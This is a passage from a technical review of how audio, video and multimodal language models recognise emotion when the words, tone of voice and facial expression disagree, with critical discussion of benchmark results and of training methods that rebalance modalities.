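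There are only 200 clips, about 50 per cell, so each percentage has a standard error of up to 7 points. Chance could explain Gemini 2.5 Flash's eight-point drop in English, but not Qwen2.5-Omni's drops of 54 and 66 points. All eight models did worse on mismatched clips in both languages. Wang and colleagues attribute the drops to the literal answer option, but they don't report how often each model chose it or give any human scores.

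### Synthetic speech with mismatched emotion

Modern speech synthesisers can copy the emotion of a short recording onto any sentence, so researchers can combine words and tone freely. For *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech*, Corrêa, Lima and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.5 write 104 sentences that were angry, happy, sad or neutral. Some name the emotion ("I'm so happy we finally adopted a puppy!") and others only imply it. The researchers then used three synthesisers to voice every sentence in each of the four tones, producing 1,248 clips.

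The prompt told the models to use only the tone of voice and to ignore the meaning of the words. These are the results for the sentences that name an emotion, spoken by the synthesiser F5-TTS:

| Model | Answer matches the voice | Answer matches the words |
|---|---|---|
| DeSTA2 | 25.6% | 95.5% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 26.2% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 26.2% | 98.7% |
| SALMONN | 26.9% | 80.9% |
| Acoustic emotion classifier | 48.0% | 31.4% |

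The second column shows that the models follow the words. The first column alone can't distinguish this from guessing between four emotions. Each sentence occurs once in each voice, so a model that always names the emotion in the words is right about the voice exactly a quarter of the time. With another synthesiser, Audio Flamingo 3 followed the words in every clip.

The link between the models' answers and the words weakens when the words are less explicit. On sentences that only imply an emotion, Audio Flamingo 3's answers match the words in 82.6% of F5-TTS clips and SALMONN's in 23.7%. SALMONN's answers match the voice in 33.3% of those clips, so it isn't using the tone well either. Across all clips and models, Corrêa and colleagues measured the association between answers and labels with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). It was 0.65 for the emotion in the words and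 0.08 for the emotion in the voice.

Forty listeners also judged a sample and identified the intended emotion in 62.0% of F5-TTS clips, 58.1% of CosyVoice2 clips and 39.4% of StyleTTS2 clips, compared with 70.8% of real recordings. A model may therefore miss the tone of a StyleTTS2 clip because the clip doesn't convey it clearly. The gap between listeners and models is much more convincing on F5-TTS, where the four models scored between 25% and 38% across the three kinds of sentence.

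In *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge*, Chen, Ho and colleagues (2026) used the same approach on a much larger scale. Their dataset, CREMA-ASIS, combines Reddit comments with the voices of 91 actors and has 77,559 clips, including 5,879 for testing. For every clip, the model has to name both the emotion in the voice and the sentiment of the words, so it doesn't have to guess which one is wanted.

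| Model | Voice correct | Words correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-audio-mini | 17.4% | 71.6% | 15.3% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 35.6% | 66.9% | 20.7% |
| Kimi-Audio | 42.1% | 72.2% | 28.5% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 42.6% | 78.0% | 32.0% |

The paper suggests that GPT-audio-mini's low score for the voice may be mainly due to 928 clips that it failed to process, which count as errors. But leaving those out raises the score only to about 21%, and always answering "angry" would get 24.7% on the full test set.

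The models rarely gave opposing answers for the voice and the words, and according to the paper they did so only when the cues in both were strong. They did best on angry voices with positive words, where Audio Flamingo 3 got both answers right in 44% of clips. The highest score on happy voices with negative words was 13%, and no model scored above 2% on sad or disgusted voices with positive words.

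Three listeners, including two of the study's authors, judged the voices in 150 of these clips. Their majority vote matched the intended emotion 64.6% of the time. The labels are therefore far from perfect, but the models still score more than 20 points below the listeners.

A third synthetic test shows why it matters to include matched clips. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict*, made 378 mismatched clips in Chinese and English, and twelve people checked that the intended emotion was clear from the voice. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.7% on these clips but 75.4% on RAVDESS, a collection of acted speech. A classifier built on the speech encoder HuBERT scored 32.9% on them but 80.1% on another acted collection. Peng and colleagues attribute these drops to the conflict between words and voice.

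The paper's own results suggest that HuBERT does badly on any unfamiliar recordings, not just those where the words and the voice conflict. The classifier had trained on other clips from the acted collection but on none of the mismatched ones. It scored only 34.4% on Emo-Emilia, which was also new to it but has no deliberate conflicts. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 70.6% on Emo-Emilia, so conflict is a much better explanation for its 34.7% on the mismatched clips, although the synthetic voices may also have lowered its score. Testing it on matched clips from the same synthesiser would show by how much.

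### Scoring disagreement in existing recordings

Deliberate conflicts are more extreme than most of the speech a system will process in use. Jing and Laban instead looked for disagreement already present in eNTERFACE'05, CMU-MOSEI and MELD. They placed the words and the voice of each clip in the same three-dimensional space of valence, arousal and dominance. They located the words using the same word list they used to measure how much transcripts reveal, and the voice using a version of wav2vec 2.0 trained on podcast speech. The distance $d$ between the two points measures the disagreement.

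To turn the distance into a probability, they fit a mixture of two bell curves to the distances in the training clips:

$$h_k(d) = \frac{w_k}{s_k\sqrt{2\pi}}\; e^{-(d-m_k)^2/(2s_k^2)}, \qquad k = 1, 2$$

Here $h_k(d)$ is the weighted height of curve $k$ at distance $d$, and $w_k$, $m_k$ and $s_k$ are the curve's weight, mean and standard deviation. If the second curve has the larger mean, the incongruence score is the probability that the clip belongs to it:

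$$p_{\text{incon}} = \frac{h_2(d)}{h_1(d) + h_2(d)}$$

Suppose the first curve has a weight of 0.6, a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.15, and the second has a weight of 0.4, a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. For a clip with a distance of 0.8, the weighted heights of the two curves are 0.22 and 0.48, so the score is $0.48/(0.22 + 0.48) \approx 0.69$.

The score agrees fairly well with human judgement. Two raters decided whether the words and voice matched in 180 eNTERFACE'05 clips. They reported a mismatch in 15% to 17% of clips with low scores, and in 85% to 92% of those with medium or high scores. The rank correlation between score and judgement was 0.65 for these clips, and 0.58 for MELD and 0.62 for MOSEI on smaller samples.

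Jing and Laban then related the score to errors by gpt-audio-1.5, again as odds ratios for a rise of one standard deviation. They adjusted for the prompt, the true emotion, the length of the clip and its transcript, and how typical the words and the voice were of any emotion. Brackets give 95% intervals:

| Dataset | Transcript only | Transcript and audio |
|---|---|---|
| eNTERFACE'05 | 0.85 (0.73 to 0.98) | 1.25 (1.04 to 1.49) |
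| CMU-MOSEI | 1.22 (1.12 to 1.33) | 1.20 (1.11 to 1.30) |
| MELD | 1.11 (1.00 to 1.24) | 1.15 (1.04 to 1.28) |

In all three datasets, errors with audio present become more likely as disagreement grows, but the effect is modest. If the model is wrong on 46% of MELD clips, an odds ratio of 1.15 raises its error rate to about 49.5%.

It is less certain that the clash between words and voice causes these errors. On MOSEI the odds ratio is just as high when the model has only the transcript and so can't be confused by the voice. High scores there may instead mark sentences that are hard to classify. On MELD the two columns are also too close to tell apart. Adding the audio clearly changes the relationship only on eNTERFACE'05, and even there the text-only estimate depends on which model processes the transcript.

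The estimates also depend on the method. When Jing and Laban measured the voice with a different network and used fewer adjustments, the association held on MOSEI but not on the other two datasets. When they counted unusable answers as errors, it almost disappeared on MOSEI. On smaller samples of MELD and MOSEI, neither Qwen2.5-Omni nor GLM-4-Voice showed a significant effect. The score is useful for finding clips to examine because it needs no emotion labels. However, a cruder check for whether the words and voice had opposite valence predicted errors more strongly on eNTERFACE'05 and MOSEI.

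### Adding audio can help or hurt

If GPT-audio only transcribed speech, adding the recording to the transcript would barely affect its accuracy. With the more detailed of Jing and Laban's two prompts, adding the recording raised accuracy from 81.4% to 90.7% on eNTERFACE'05 and lowered it from 60.6% to 54.0% on MELD. The simpler prompt produced smaller changes in the same directions. The eNTERFACE'05 test set has fewer than 130 clips, so the gain there amounts to about a dozen more correct answers. The loss on MELD is more reliable because it was measured on around 2,000 clips.

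These results suggest that audio language models do not ignore the voice. On MELD, the sound changes enough answers to make performance noticeably worse. It should help there, because MELD has the most misleading words. In 23.9% of its high-disagreement clips, the voice points to the right emotion and the words to a wrong one, compared with about 3% on eNTERFACE'05.

Jing and Laban suggest that the model picks up vocal cues but fails to reconcile them with the words. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, found compatible evidence in four other models, whose internal states often contain information about tone that their answers don't fully reflect. MELD's recordings may also be part of the problem, because they contain audience laughter and other speakers, and some clips include speech missing from the transcript. The detailed prompt also includes instructions for resolving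 conflicts, which might lead the model to overrule the words too often. That would explain why MELD accuracy fell by 6.6 points with this prompt and by only 1.7 with the simpler one.

### Why trained classifiers gain from disagreement

Jing and Laban also trained ordinary classifiers on the six numbers behind the score, three for the words and three for the voice. On eNTERFACE'05, the classifiers reached 85% to 96% accuracy and did better on clips with more disagreement.

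Such a classifier represents very unpleasant words in a calm voice as a point in a six-dimensional space, not as a contradiction. If most training clips near that point are sad, the combination is good evidence of sadness. A large gap between the words and the voice can make a clip easier to classify by moving it further from other emotions. GPT-audio has had no such training on this dataset, so it has to interpret the combination without those examples.

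That can't be the full explanation, because a classifier with only the three numbers for the words gained just as much. Its odds ratio was 0.80, against 0.82 with all six numbers. Strong wording probably accounts for much of the gain. For example, suppose two sentences have valences of -0.7 and -0.2, and both are spoken in a voice with a valence of -0.1. The first has the larger gap because its words are more extreme, and extreme words are also easier to classify.

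Script leakage in eNTERFACE'05 probably helps the classifiers too. The same sentence always produces the same three numbers for the words, so a classifier can learn to recognise it. The contrast with GPT-audio is therefore weak evidence about how audio language models combine words and voice. A fairer comparison would use classifiers trained without the test sentences.

### Newer models

Model generations can differ greatly. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) tested models on the same sentences in seven speaking styles, where guessing would score 14.3%. Qwen2-Audio identified the style 19.7% of the time and its successor, Qwen2.5-Omni, 53.7%. Qwen2-Audio labelled "Go to hell!" angry or disgusted in six of the seven styles, whereas Qwen2.5-Omni's answers varied with the delivery. But when a sentence named an emotion, as in "I am really, really happy", each model gave a single answer for all seven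 styles. Qwen2.5-Omni can detect differences in tone, but strong emotional cues in the words override them, which helps explain why it did relatively well here but poorly on mismatched clips.

A model can also respond to the voice but misinterpret it. *When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026) tested sarcasm detection in models from the Qwen Omni family. Changing only the pitch and pauses made them label up to 60% of sincere clips as sarcastic. They seem to have learned a stereotype of expressive speech that differs from how sarcastic speakers in the datasets sound. In *CLASH* (2026), altering the sound raised Qwen3-Omni's internal score for sarcasm on 82.5% of MUStARD utterances, yet the model answered "not sarcastic" every time. The size of the change in score barely distinguished sarcastic utterances from sincere ones, with an AUC of 0.524, where 0.5 is chance.

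Asking for a single label may hide some of what models can detect in a voice. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) found that models are better at comparing emotional states than at labelling one utterance. In a conflict test, researchers could therefore also play a model two versions of a sentence and ask which sounds angrier.

*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) tests whether the voice changes what a model does, using 206 items in which a vocal cue, such as sarcasm or a whisper, should alter the decision. A system that worked only from the words scored 0.34. Qwen3.8-Omni did clearly better, at 0.56, but gpt-audio (0.31), Grok Voice (0.32) and the real-time version of Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash (0.34) did not beat the words-only system. On a separate probe, gpt-audio still gave the right answer 69% of the time. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026), whose tests include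 Gemini 3.8 and MiMo-2.6-Pro, describes the same gap between recognizing a vocal cue and acting on it when speakers are frustrated.

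## Testing video models when the face disagrees with the words or the voice

When the words and the voice disagree, most audio language models follow the words. Video adds a third signal, which makes it harder to predict how much a model will rely on each. In clips of people talking, models often rely least on the face, but in tests with pictures of animals or machines, the picture usually determines the answer.

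### Clips in which only the face or only the voice is right

Han, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Bridging Emotion Conflicts for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning*, introduced CA-MER, a test of 1,500 clips from films and TV. It has three subsets of 500 clips:

- Video-aligned clips, in which the face shows the true emotion and the audio suggests another.
- Audio-aligned clips, in which the audio conveys the true emotion and the face suggests another.
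- Consistent clips, in which both convey the true emotion.

In one video-aligned clip, a man speaks calmly although his wife has amnesia and no longer recognises him. His face looks sad, and the correct answer matches his expression.

The models describe the emotion in their own words. ChatGPT extracts the emotion terms from each description, and accuracy depends on how well those terms match the label.

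| Model | Inputs | Video-aligned | Audio-aligned | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | Audio, text | 29.4% | 53.4% | 47.7% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | Video, text | 40.7% | 41.1% | 49.3% |
| Chat-UniVi | Video, text | 43.4% | 42.3% | 50.4% |
| VITA-1.5 | All three | 49.4% | 57.5% | 57.2% |
| Emotion-LLaMA | All three | 47.7% | 59.9% | 59.2% |

Emotion-LLaMA, a model trained specifically to recognise and explain emotions, scores 12.3 points lower on clips where the face is right and the audio is misleading than on clips where the reverse is true. The standard error of that difference is about 3 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The model's accuracy is about the same when the face is misleading as when face and audio agree, but misleading audio lowers it by more than 11 points.

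The labels need some caution, because models helped to produce them. GPT-4o labelled the silent frames and the audio separately, and a version of Emotion-LLaMA labelled the whole clip. If the label for the whole clip matched the one for the audio but not the one for the frames, the clip was classed as audio-aligned. Emotion-LLaMA's labels therefore helped determine which modality counted as correct in a test later used to evaluate Emotion-LLaMA. If the labelling version leaned towards the audio, some clips in which the face showed the person's real emotion would have ended up in the audio-aligned subset, where answers that follow the audio are scored as correct.

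Three annotators checked all the labels, which limits this problem. Human ratings also follow the same pattern as the accuracies. Three people scored Emotion-LLaMA's explanations from 1 to 10 on 100 clips per subset. The average scores were 5.65 for video-aligned clips, 6.39 for audio-aligned clips and 6.83 for consistent ones.

### Is it the voice or the words?

Han and colleagues conclude that the models rely too much on audio, but a recording also contains the words, and CA-MER has no separate text label. GPT-4o had instructions to describe the speaker's tone and speed when labelling the audio, but nothing stopped it from using what the speaker said. In one video-aligned clip, a character looks worried while the speech is about eating dumplings, and the reference explanation seems to treat this harmless topic as part of the audio evidence. A model whose answer matches the audio label for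 such a clip may be relying on the words.

For the two models that receive no audio, accuracy differs by only about a point between video-aligned and audio-aligned clips. If these models relied on the face, they should do much better on the video-aligned clips, because the face is misleading in the audio-aligned ones. Their correct answers on audio-aligned clips most likely come from the subtitles, provided that these are part of the text input that Han and colleagues list for every model.

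The words probably don't fully explain the results, because SALMONN, which receives audio but no video, scores about 12 points higher on audio-aligned clips than the two models without audio. The models differ in other ways too, but the gap suggests that the sound adds information that the subtitles lack.

An experiment on Emotion-LLaMA's inputs also suggests that the words are not the only influence. The model receives 256 vectors for the video and only one for the audio. Han and colleagues trained new versions in which they repeated the audio vector, up to 256 times. The copies added no information, but accuracy rose on video-aligned clips and fell on audio-aligned ones. With 256 copies, the model did better when the face conveyed the correct emotion than when the audio did, a reversal that a general preference for words would not predict.

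One could separate the two explanations by replacing each soundtrack with a neutral synthetic reading of the same words, as Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues did with podcast speech. If accuracy on audio-aligned clips barely fell, most of the "audio bias" would be a bias toward the words.

### Separate labels for text, audio and video

EmoMM, a dataset that Sun and colleagues built from 2,000 clips each from MOSI and CH-SIMS v2.0, has separate text labels. The MOSI clips originally had only overall labels, so five annotators labelled all the transcripts, then all the recordings and finally all the silent videos. This order was meant to make them less likely to remember a clip's words when they judged the face. For the recordings, they were told to concentrate on the delivery and not use the words as the main cue.

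On average, the text labels are closest to the overall labels, but not in both datasets. In the table, a score of 1 means perfect agreement, and an average difference of one class on the five-class scale lowers the score by 0.25.

| Label | MOSI | CH-SIMS v2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.800 | 0.826 | 0.813 |
| Audio | 0.727 | 0.885 | 0.806 |
| Video | 0.654 | 0.874 | 0.764 |

Following the text is a good strategy on the MOSI half of EmoMM, where text is the best guide to the overall label, but a poor one on the CH-SIMS v2.0 half, where text is the worst guide.

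Sun and colleagues call a clip aligned if its separate labels for text, audio and video all have the same polarity as the overall label, and conflicting if at least one doesn't. Using Shapley values, they found that the three contribute about equally to accuracy on aligned clips. On conflicting clips, video's share falls from 33.3% to 20.8%, a drop they call "video contribution collapse".

Part of the fall could happen even with an ideal model, because a facial expression that disagrees with the overall label can't improve accuracy much. In the MOSI half, the video labels are the furthest from the overall labels, and 738 of the 2,000 video labels are neutral, compared with 298 of the text labels. Many of the conflicts there may be strong opinions delivered with a blank face.

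Another of their measures is better evidence of neglect. They selected the clips in which exactly one modality disagrees with the overall label. The model's answer had the right polarity 85.7% of the time when text was among the modalities that agreed with the label, and 70.6% of the time when video was. Audio fell in between.

These figures overlap because two modalities agree with the overall label in every such clip. Suppose a model is right in 90% of clips when the face is the odd one out, 80% when the voice is and 60% when the text is, with equal numbers of each. The figures would then be 85% for text, 75% for audio and 70% for video. A higher figure for text than for video means that the model makes more errors when the words are misleading than when the face is.

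The comparison is simpler when the model receives only two modalities, one right and one wrong. The model answered correctly in 80.6% of cases when the text was right, but in only 57.8% when the video was right. Even this gap doesn't prove that the model favors text unreasonably, since "I hated it" is a clearer cue than a faint smile.

### Masking the background

Sun and colleagues suspected that the face was getting lost in the rest of the picture. Much of the video input shows walls, furniture and other irrelevant things. They used software to find the person in each frame and masked everything else, which reduced the video to roughly the size of the audio. Then they calculated what video adds on conflicting clips:

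$$\Delta V = \text{Acc}(\text{text, audio, video}) - \text{Acc}(\text{text, audio})$$

$\Delta V$ was negative with the full picture, meaning the model did better without the video, but became positive when only the person was visible. The prompts and scoring stayed the same, so the original footage contained useful information that the model had failed to use.

However, the masking both removed distracting content and shortened the input. Keeping an equally large but random part of the picture would show how much length alone matters. Han and colleagues' experiment with copied audio vectors suggests that it matters somewhat, since there too the face gained influence when the video and audio inputs became more similar in size. Both teams then built corrections, called MoSEAR and CHASE, that shift a model's attention between modalities.

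Gemini 3 Pro did best among the models tested on EmoMM without such a correction, with a five-class accuracy of 59.9% on aligned clips and 56.2% on conflicting ones. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 52.1% and 46.5%. The test set has about 800 clips with complete inputs, so the standard error of each model's gap is at least 3.5 points, and Gemini's 3.7-point gap could easily be chance. I would not conclude that Gemini 3 Pro handles conflict well, because it got more than 40% of the conflicting clips wrong.

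### Larger drops in older networks

Wang and Wu found a much larger effect of conflict in 2024. They identified 661 conflicting clips in CH-SIMS v2.0, picked 173 with severe conflicts and compared them with 173 aligned clips. The other 488 conflicting clips stayed in the training data. Eleven fusion networks reached two-class accuracies of 62% to 68% on the conflicting clips and 75% to 89% on the aligned ones. TETFN, the most accurate network on aligned clips, fell from 89.4% to 66.1% on conflicting ones.

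With 173 clips, the standard error is about 3.6 points, so the ranking of the networks on conflicting clips is unreliable. For most networks, the drop in accuracy is too large to be chance, but its cause is less certain. When positive words accompany a negative face, the overall label may be close to zero, so a small error can give the prediction the wrong sign. It's also unclear from the accuracies alone whether the networks followed the words, the voice or the face, but comparing their predictions with the separate labels would show this.

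Wang and Wu also tested Video-LLaMA, an early multimodal language model, on 200 clips, with four worked examples in each prompt. It was right on 43.4% of conflicting clips and 52.1% of aligned ones, but the choice of examples, rather than conflict in the clips, seems to explain the whole gap. In both cases, the examples were of the same kind as the clip. When aligned clips came with conflicting examples instead, the model scored 43.3%.

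### Omni-modal models that follow the picture

Studies of conflict outside emotion recognition have found nearly the opposite ranking. In *Beyond Text-Dominance*, Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave ten omni-modal models a sentence, a still image and a sound that referred to different things, such as an animal, a vehicle and a musical instrument. The models had to choose which of three options, one matching each modality, best described the example's main subject.

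No model chose the sound in more than about a fifth of cases, and eight of the ten chose the image more than half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the image in 72% of cases and the text in 7%. The two exceptions, Qwen3-Omni and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5, each chose the text 52% of the time. But when Yan and colleagues removed the sound, these two also chose the image more often than the text. So which of two modalities a model favours can depend on whether a third is present.

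In *Tri-PvP*, Piao, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the form of the evidence separately from its modality. For example, an image can be a photograph of a cat or a picture of the sentence "A cat is involved here", and the audio can be a meow or a voice speaking that sentence. They combined both forms of image and audio with a conflicting written statement to make 8,000 items, a quarter of them about emotion.

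Five models were tested on four combinations each, and in 18 of the 20 tests the model based its answers on the image more often than on anything else. The image's influence depended on its form, though. When the audio was a spoken statement, Qwen2.5-Omni followed the image 49.7% of the time if it was a photograph and 12.7% of the time if it was a written sentence.

When the image was a photograph, Gemma 4 E4B followed a natural sound in 0.9% of cases and a spoken statement in 25.4%. Audio can therefore gain influence when it contains language, which makes word bias in CA-MER more plausible. The evidence is indirect, though, because the spoken statements name an answer outright and film dialogue rarely does.

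Visual input can also dominate when models recognize emotion. In *Physics-based phenomenological characterization of cross-modal bias in multimodal models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemma 3n on CREMA-D, a dataset in which 91 actors say the same few sentences with different emotions. The models received the face and voice together, the face with silence, or the voice with blank frames.

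Both models made similar mistakes when given the face and voice together as when given the face alone. Given only the voice, Gemma 3n strongly tended to answer "neutral" when it was wrong, but this tendency almost disappeared when the face was present. Kim and colleagues conclude that the video suppresses the influence of the audio. The pattern fits that conclusion, but they compared diagrams of the errors, and most of the clips are ordinary performances with no deliberate conflict between face and voice. Pairing an angry face with a sad voice would test this more directly.

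Newer models do well from video without sound. In Gao, Jia and colleagues' *E3mo-Bench* (2026), the best scores for perceiving a person's expressed emotion came from two models that received only video, Qwen3.5-VL (62.4%) and GPT-5.4 (61.7%). Qwen3-Omni, which also received audio, scored 61.4%, compared with 40.1% for guessing. The two audio-only models scored close to or below guessing, but they date from 2023 and 2024, so their results are weak evidence that voices carry little information about emotion. About 30% of the clips in the larger part of the dataset have conflicting cues or mixed emotions, and the combined scores don't show how the models handle those clips.

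Visual input does not always dominate, even in recent models. In *EmAvatar* (2026), a study of systems that respond to a user's emotions, text alone gave better emotion recognition than audio or video alone, and Qwen3-Omni did better still with all three.

### Why the rankings differ

| Study | Material | Task | Input with the most influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Film and TV clips | Describe the emotion | Audio |
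| Sun and colleagues | MOSI and CH-SIMS v2.0 clips | Rate the sentiment | Text |
| Kim and colleagues | Actors saying fixed sentences | Name the emotion in the face and voice | Face |
| Yan and colleagues | Unrelated sentence, image and sound | Choose the main subject | Image, in eight of ten models |
| Piao and colleagues | Unrelated statement, image and audio | Answer an open question | Image, in 18 of 20 cases |

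Differences in the test material probably explain much of the disagreement. A photograph of a dog is unambiguous, but a slightly tense mouth may appear for a second in a video full of other details. Words matter less in CREMA-D, where the same sentence is spoken with different emotions, than in MOSI, where they usually state the speaker's opinion.

The results also depend on the model. Emotion-LLaMA compresses the audio into one vector, while other models use dozens or hundreds. Jing and Laban found that disagreement between words and voice can affect two models differently even when both receive only the transcript and are about equally accurate. But the model can't be the only cause, since Qwen2.5-Omni favoured the image in Yan and colleagues' test and followed the words in many of the speech tests. These two results are compatible, because every model in Yan and colleagues' study also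 chose text over sound when given only those two.

The prompt and the settings can change which input a family of models follows most. Qwen3-Omni slightly favoured text in Yan and colleagues' multiple-choice test, but followed the image most often under all four of Piao and colleagues' conditions. Piao and colleagues used open questions and a version of the model that reasons before it answers. A question about "the emotion in the face and voice" also directs a model to the face, while "what is this mainly about?" does not. Finding out which of these differences matters would require running the same model on the same clips and varying one of them at a time.

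The studies measure different things. Yan and colleagues count how often a model's answer matches each input, and they treat no answer as correct. Sun and colleagues measure accuracy against human labels, so if the annotators always followed the face, a model that did the same would seem to use video well.

### Who decides the right answer?

On a conflict item, which models are right depends on whether the label describes the words, the face or the speaker's feelings. The choice hardly matters on ordinary clips, because the three mostly agree.

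In MOSI and CH-SIMS, the overall label comes from people who watched the whole clip, so it reflects how the speaker came across to them, including any tendency they had to trust faces over words. CREMA-D labels each clip with the emotion the actor was supposed to show and the emotions that raters perceived from the face, the voice or both. If an actor tries to look sad but most viewers see a neutral face, a model that answers "neutral" matches the viewers' ratings but not the intended emotion.

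Piao and colleagues count a response as unbiased if it points out the conflict between their three inputs or reports all three without picking one, because none of the inputs is more reliable than the others. Such responses were most common when all the evidence took the form of statements, making up 60.1% of responses from Qwen2.5-Omni but only 11.6% from Gemini 3 Flash and 1.5% from Qwen3-Omni. This standard suits unrelated pictures and sounds better than it suits sarcasm, where the flat delivery of a compliment is itself evidence of what the speaker means.

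In *Beyond Multimodal Emotion Conflict*, a proposal for a new dataset, Wang and Zhou (2026) object to treating conflict as a sign of hidden emotion. A smile with sad words may hide sadness, but it may also reflect mixed feelings, a personal habit or the situation. People can also hide an emotion without visible conflict. Wang and Zhou propose separate labels for the expressed emotion, the internal emotion and whether the person was concealing it. The last two would need support from the person's own report or from the way the recording was made, such as filming someone who tries to keep a straight face during a horror film.

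Wang and Zhou also repeat a popular claim that faces convey 55% of emotion, voices 38% and words 7%. These figures come from 1960s experiments in which people judged single words spoken in different tones, or a word paired with a photograph of a face. They are not a sound basis for deciding how much weight a model should give each modality in ordinary conversation.

For many existing conflict items, nobody can obtain the speaker's own report of what they felt. CA-MER and CH-SIMS use films and television, where the actor may not feel what the character feels. The character's feelings also depend on the story, so a model given only a few seconds of the film may be unable to infer how the man with the calm voice feels about his wife's amnesia.

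## Why training favours text, and ways to correct it

Text reliance has several causes, and a correction aimed at one may do nothing about the others. If the audio features contain no information about emotion, no training method can make a network use them. If they contain it, the network may not learn to extract it, or may extract it but give it too little weight in the prediction. Accidental links between words and labels, which CLUE and similar corrections target, are a separate problem.

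### Pretrained text encoders and hand-designed audio features

When a sentiment network starts training, its text encoder has usually already learned from a vast amount of writing. BERT can represent "not bad at all" sensibly before it is trained on any sentiment labels. For years, the audio and video encoders in the same networks were trained from scratch on hand-designed measurements of pitch or facial muscles. In *A Conflict-Aware Penalty and Statistical Loss Framework for Balancing Modalities*, Dai, Liang and Mai (2026) attribute the dominance of text in training to this difference.

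Two studies of CMU-MOSEI show how much the features matter. Lin and Hu (2023), in *MissModal*, used BERT for the text and hand-designed features for the rest. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *To Fuse or to Drop?*, used pretrained networks throughout: RoBERTa for text, the speech recogniser Whisper for audio, and CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, for video. These are the mean absolute errors with one modality at a time:

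| Input | Lin and Hu | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.545 | 0.567 |
| Audio | 0.839 | 0.594 |
| Video | 0.840 | 0.802 |

Audio-only predictions from the hand-designed features had a correlation of 0.04 with the true scores and a two-class accuracy of 71.0%, the same as always answering "positive". With Whisper, audio did almost as well as text. The studies differ in other ways, but such a large gap probably comes mostly from the features. However, much of Whisper's advantage may come from the words in the recording, as with other speech networks.

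Better features don't solve the problem on their own. On MELD, Yu and colleagues' text-only model reached a weighted F1 of 67.0%, but a model that simply joined the features of all three modalities reached only 64.5%. Part of the problem must therefore come from how the network learns from the modalities together.

### How one modality takes over

A network learns by gradient descent. After each batch of clips, the training algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss, which measures the network's error, and then adjusts the weight to lower it. For the encoder of modality $m$, with weights $\theta_m$ and output $z_m$, this gradient has three factors:

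$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_m} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{y}} \cdot \frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial z_m} \cdot \frac{\partial z_m}{\partial \theta_m}$$

The factor $\partial L / \partial \hat{y}$ is the same for every modality because it depends only on how wrong the joint prediction $\hat{y}$ is.

Suppose a network adds a text score to an audio score and turns the sum into a probability $p$ that the clip is positive. For a positive clip, training scales the corrections to both encoders by $1-p$. At the start both scores are 0, so $p$ is 0.5 and the scaling factor is 0.5. Once the text score has risen to 3, with the audio score still at 0, $p$ is about 0.95 and the factor is about 0.05. The audio encoder then gets about a tenth of the correction it got at the start, although it has learned nothing.

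Clips with misleading words should keep the audio encoder learning. If the text score for a positive clip is -2, for example, the factor that scales the audio encoder's gradient is 0.88. But a large pretrained text encoder may memorise most of the 1,284 training clips in CMU-MOSI, including the misleading ones, leaving few errors for the audio encoder to correct.

*Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022) describes networks as greedy because they favour whichever modality lets them reduce the loss fastest. It also introduced a measure of the imbalance, the conditional utilisation rate, for networks whose branches, one per modality, exchange information. A modality's rate is the relative change in the other branch's accuracy when the exchange is blocked. In an invented example, the text branch scores 80% with information from the audio and 79% without it, while the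 audio branch scores 78% with information from the text and 52% without it. The rates are then about 1% for audio and 33% for text. A large difference between the rates doesn't prove that training went wrong, since it would also appear if the audio had little to add.

*Modality Competition* (2022) models joint training mathematically. In its model, the network learns only the modalities that happen to best fit the random starting weights of their encoders, and these may not be the most informative ones. Chance probably matters less in sentiment networks, because the pretrained text encoder gives text a large initial advantage.

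### Changing the gradients

The best-known correction for this is OGM-GE, from *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation* (2022). At each training step, it compares how strongly each modality supports the correct answers and shrinks the gradient of the stronger one, which gives the weaker encoder time to catch up. It also adds random noise to training. *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2024) adds a variant that randomly drops the stronger modality's features, so that the network sometimes has to predict without them. *Classifier-guided Gradient Modulation for Enhanced Multimodal Learning* (2024) changes the direction of the update as well as its size, pulling it towards a weighted average of the updates that each modality would produce alone.

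Instead of holding back the strong modality, one can boost the weak ones. Vo, Fayek and Nguyen (2026), in *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning*, attach a small linear classifier to each encoder to measure how well its output predicts the label. The classifier has no influence on the encoder. If its accuracy for modality $m$ is $P_m$, they multiply that encoder's gradient by

$$1 + \alpha \, \frac{P_{\max} - P_m}{P_{\max} - P_{\min}}$$

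If accuracy is 80% for text, 60% for video and 50% for audio, and $\alpha$ is 0.75, the multipliers are 1, 1.5 and 1.75 respectively. The formula divides by the gap between the best and worst encoders, so the worst one gets almost the full boost whether it trails by 30 percentage points or by 3.

The benefit depends heavily on the dataset. These are mean accuracies over five seeds:

| Training method | CREMA-D | CMU-MOSI | CH-SIMS |
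|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 61.6% | 72.4% | 70.4% |
| OGM-GE | 69.1% | 72.7% | 72.5% |
| OGM-GE with boosting | 71.5% | 72.6% | 72.4% |

On CREMA-D, the network receives only the voice and the face, and the voice dominates in ordinary training. With both corrections, a linear classifier on the face encoder's output improved by 9.4 points, while one on the voice encoder's output lost only 0.8. Ordinary training had therefore left some of the information in the face unused.

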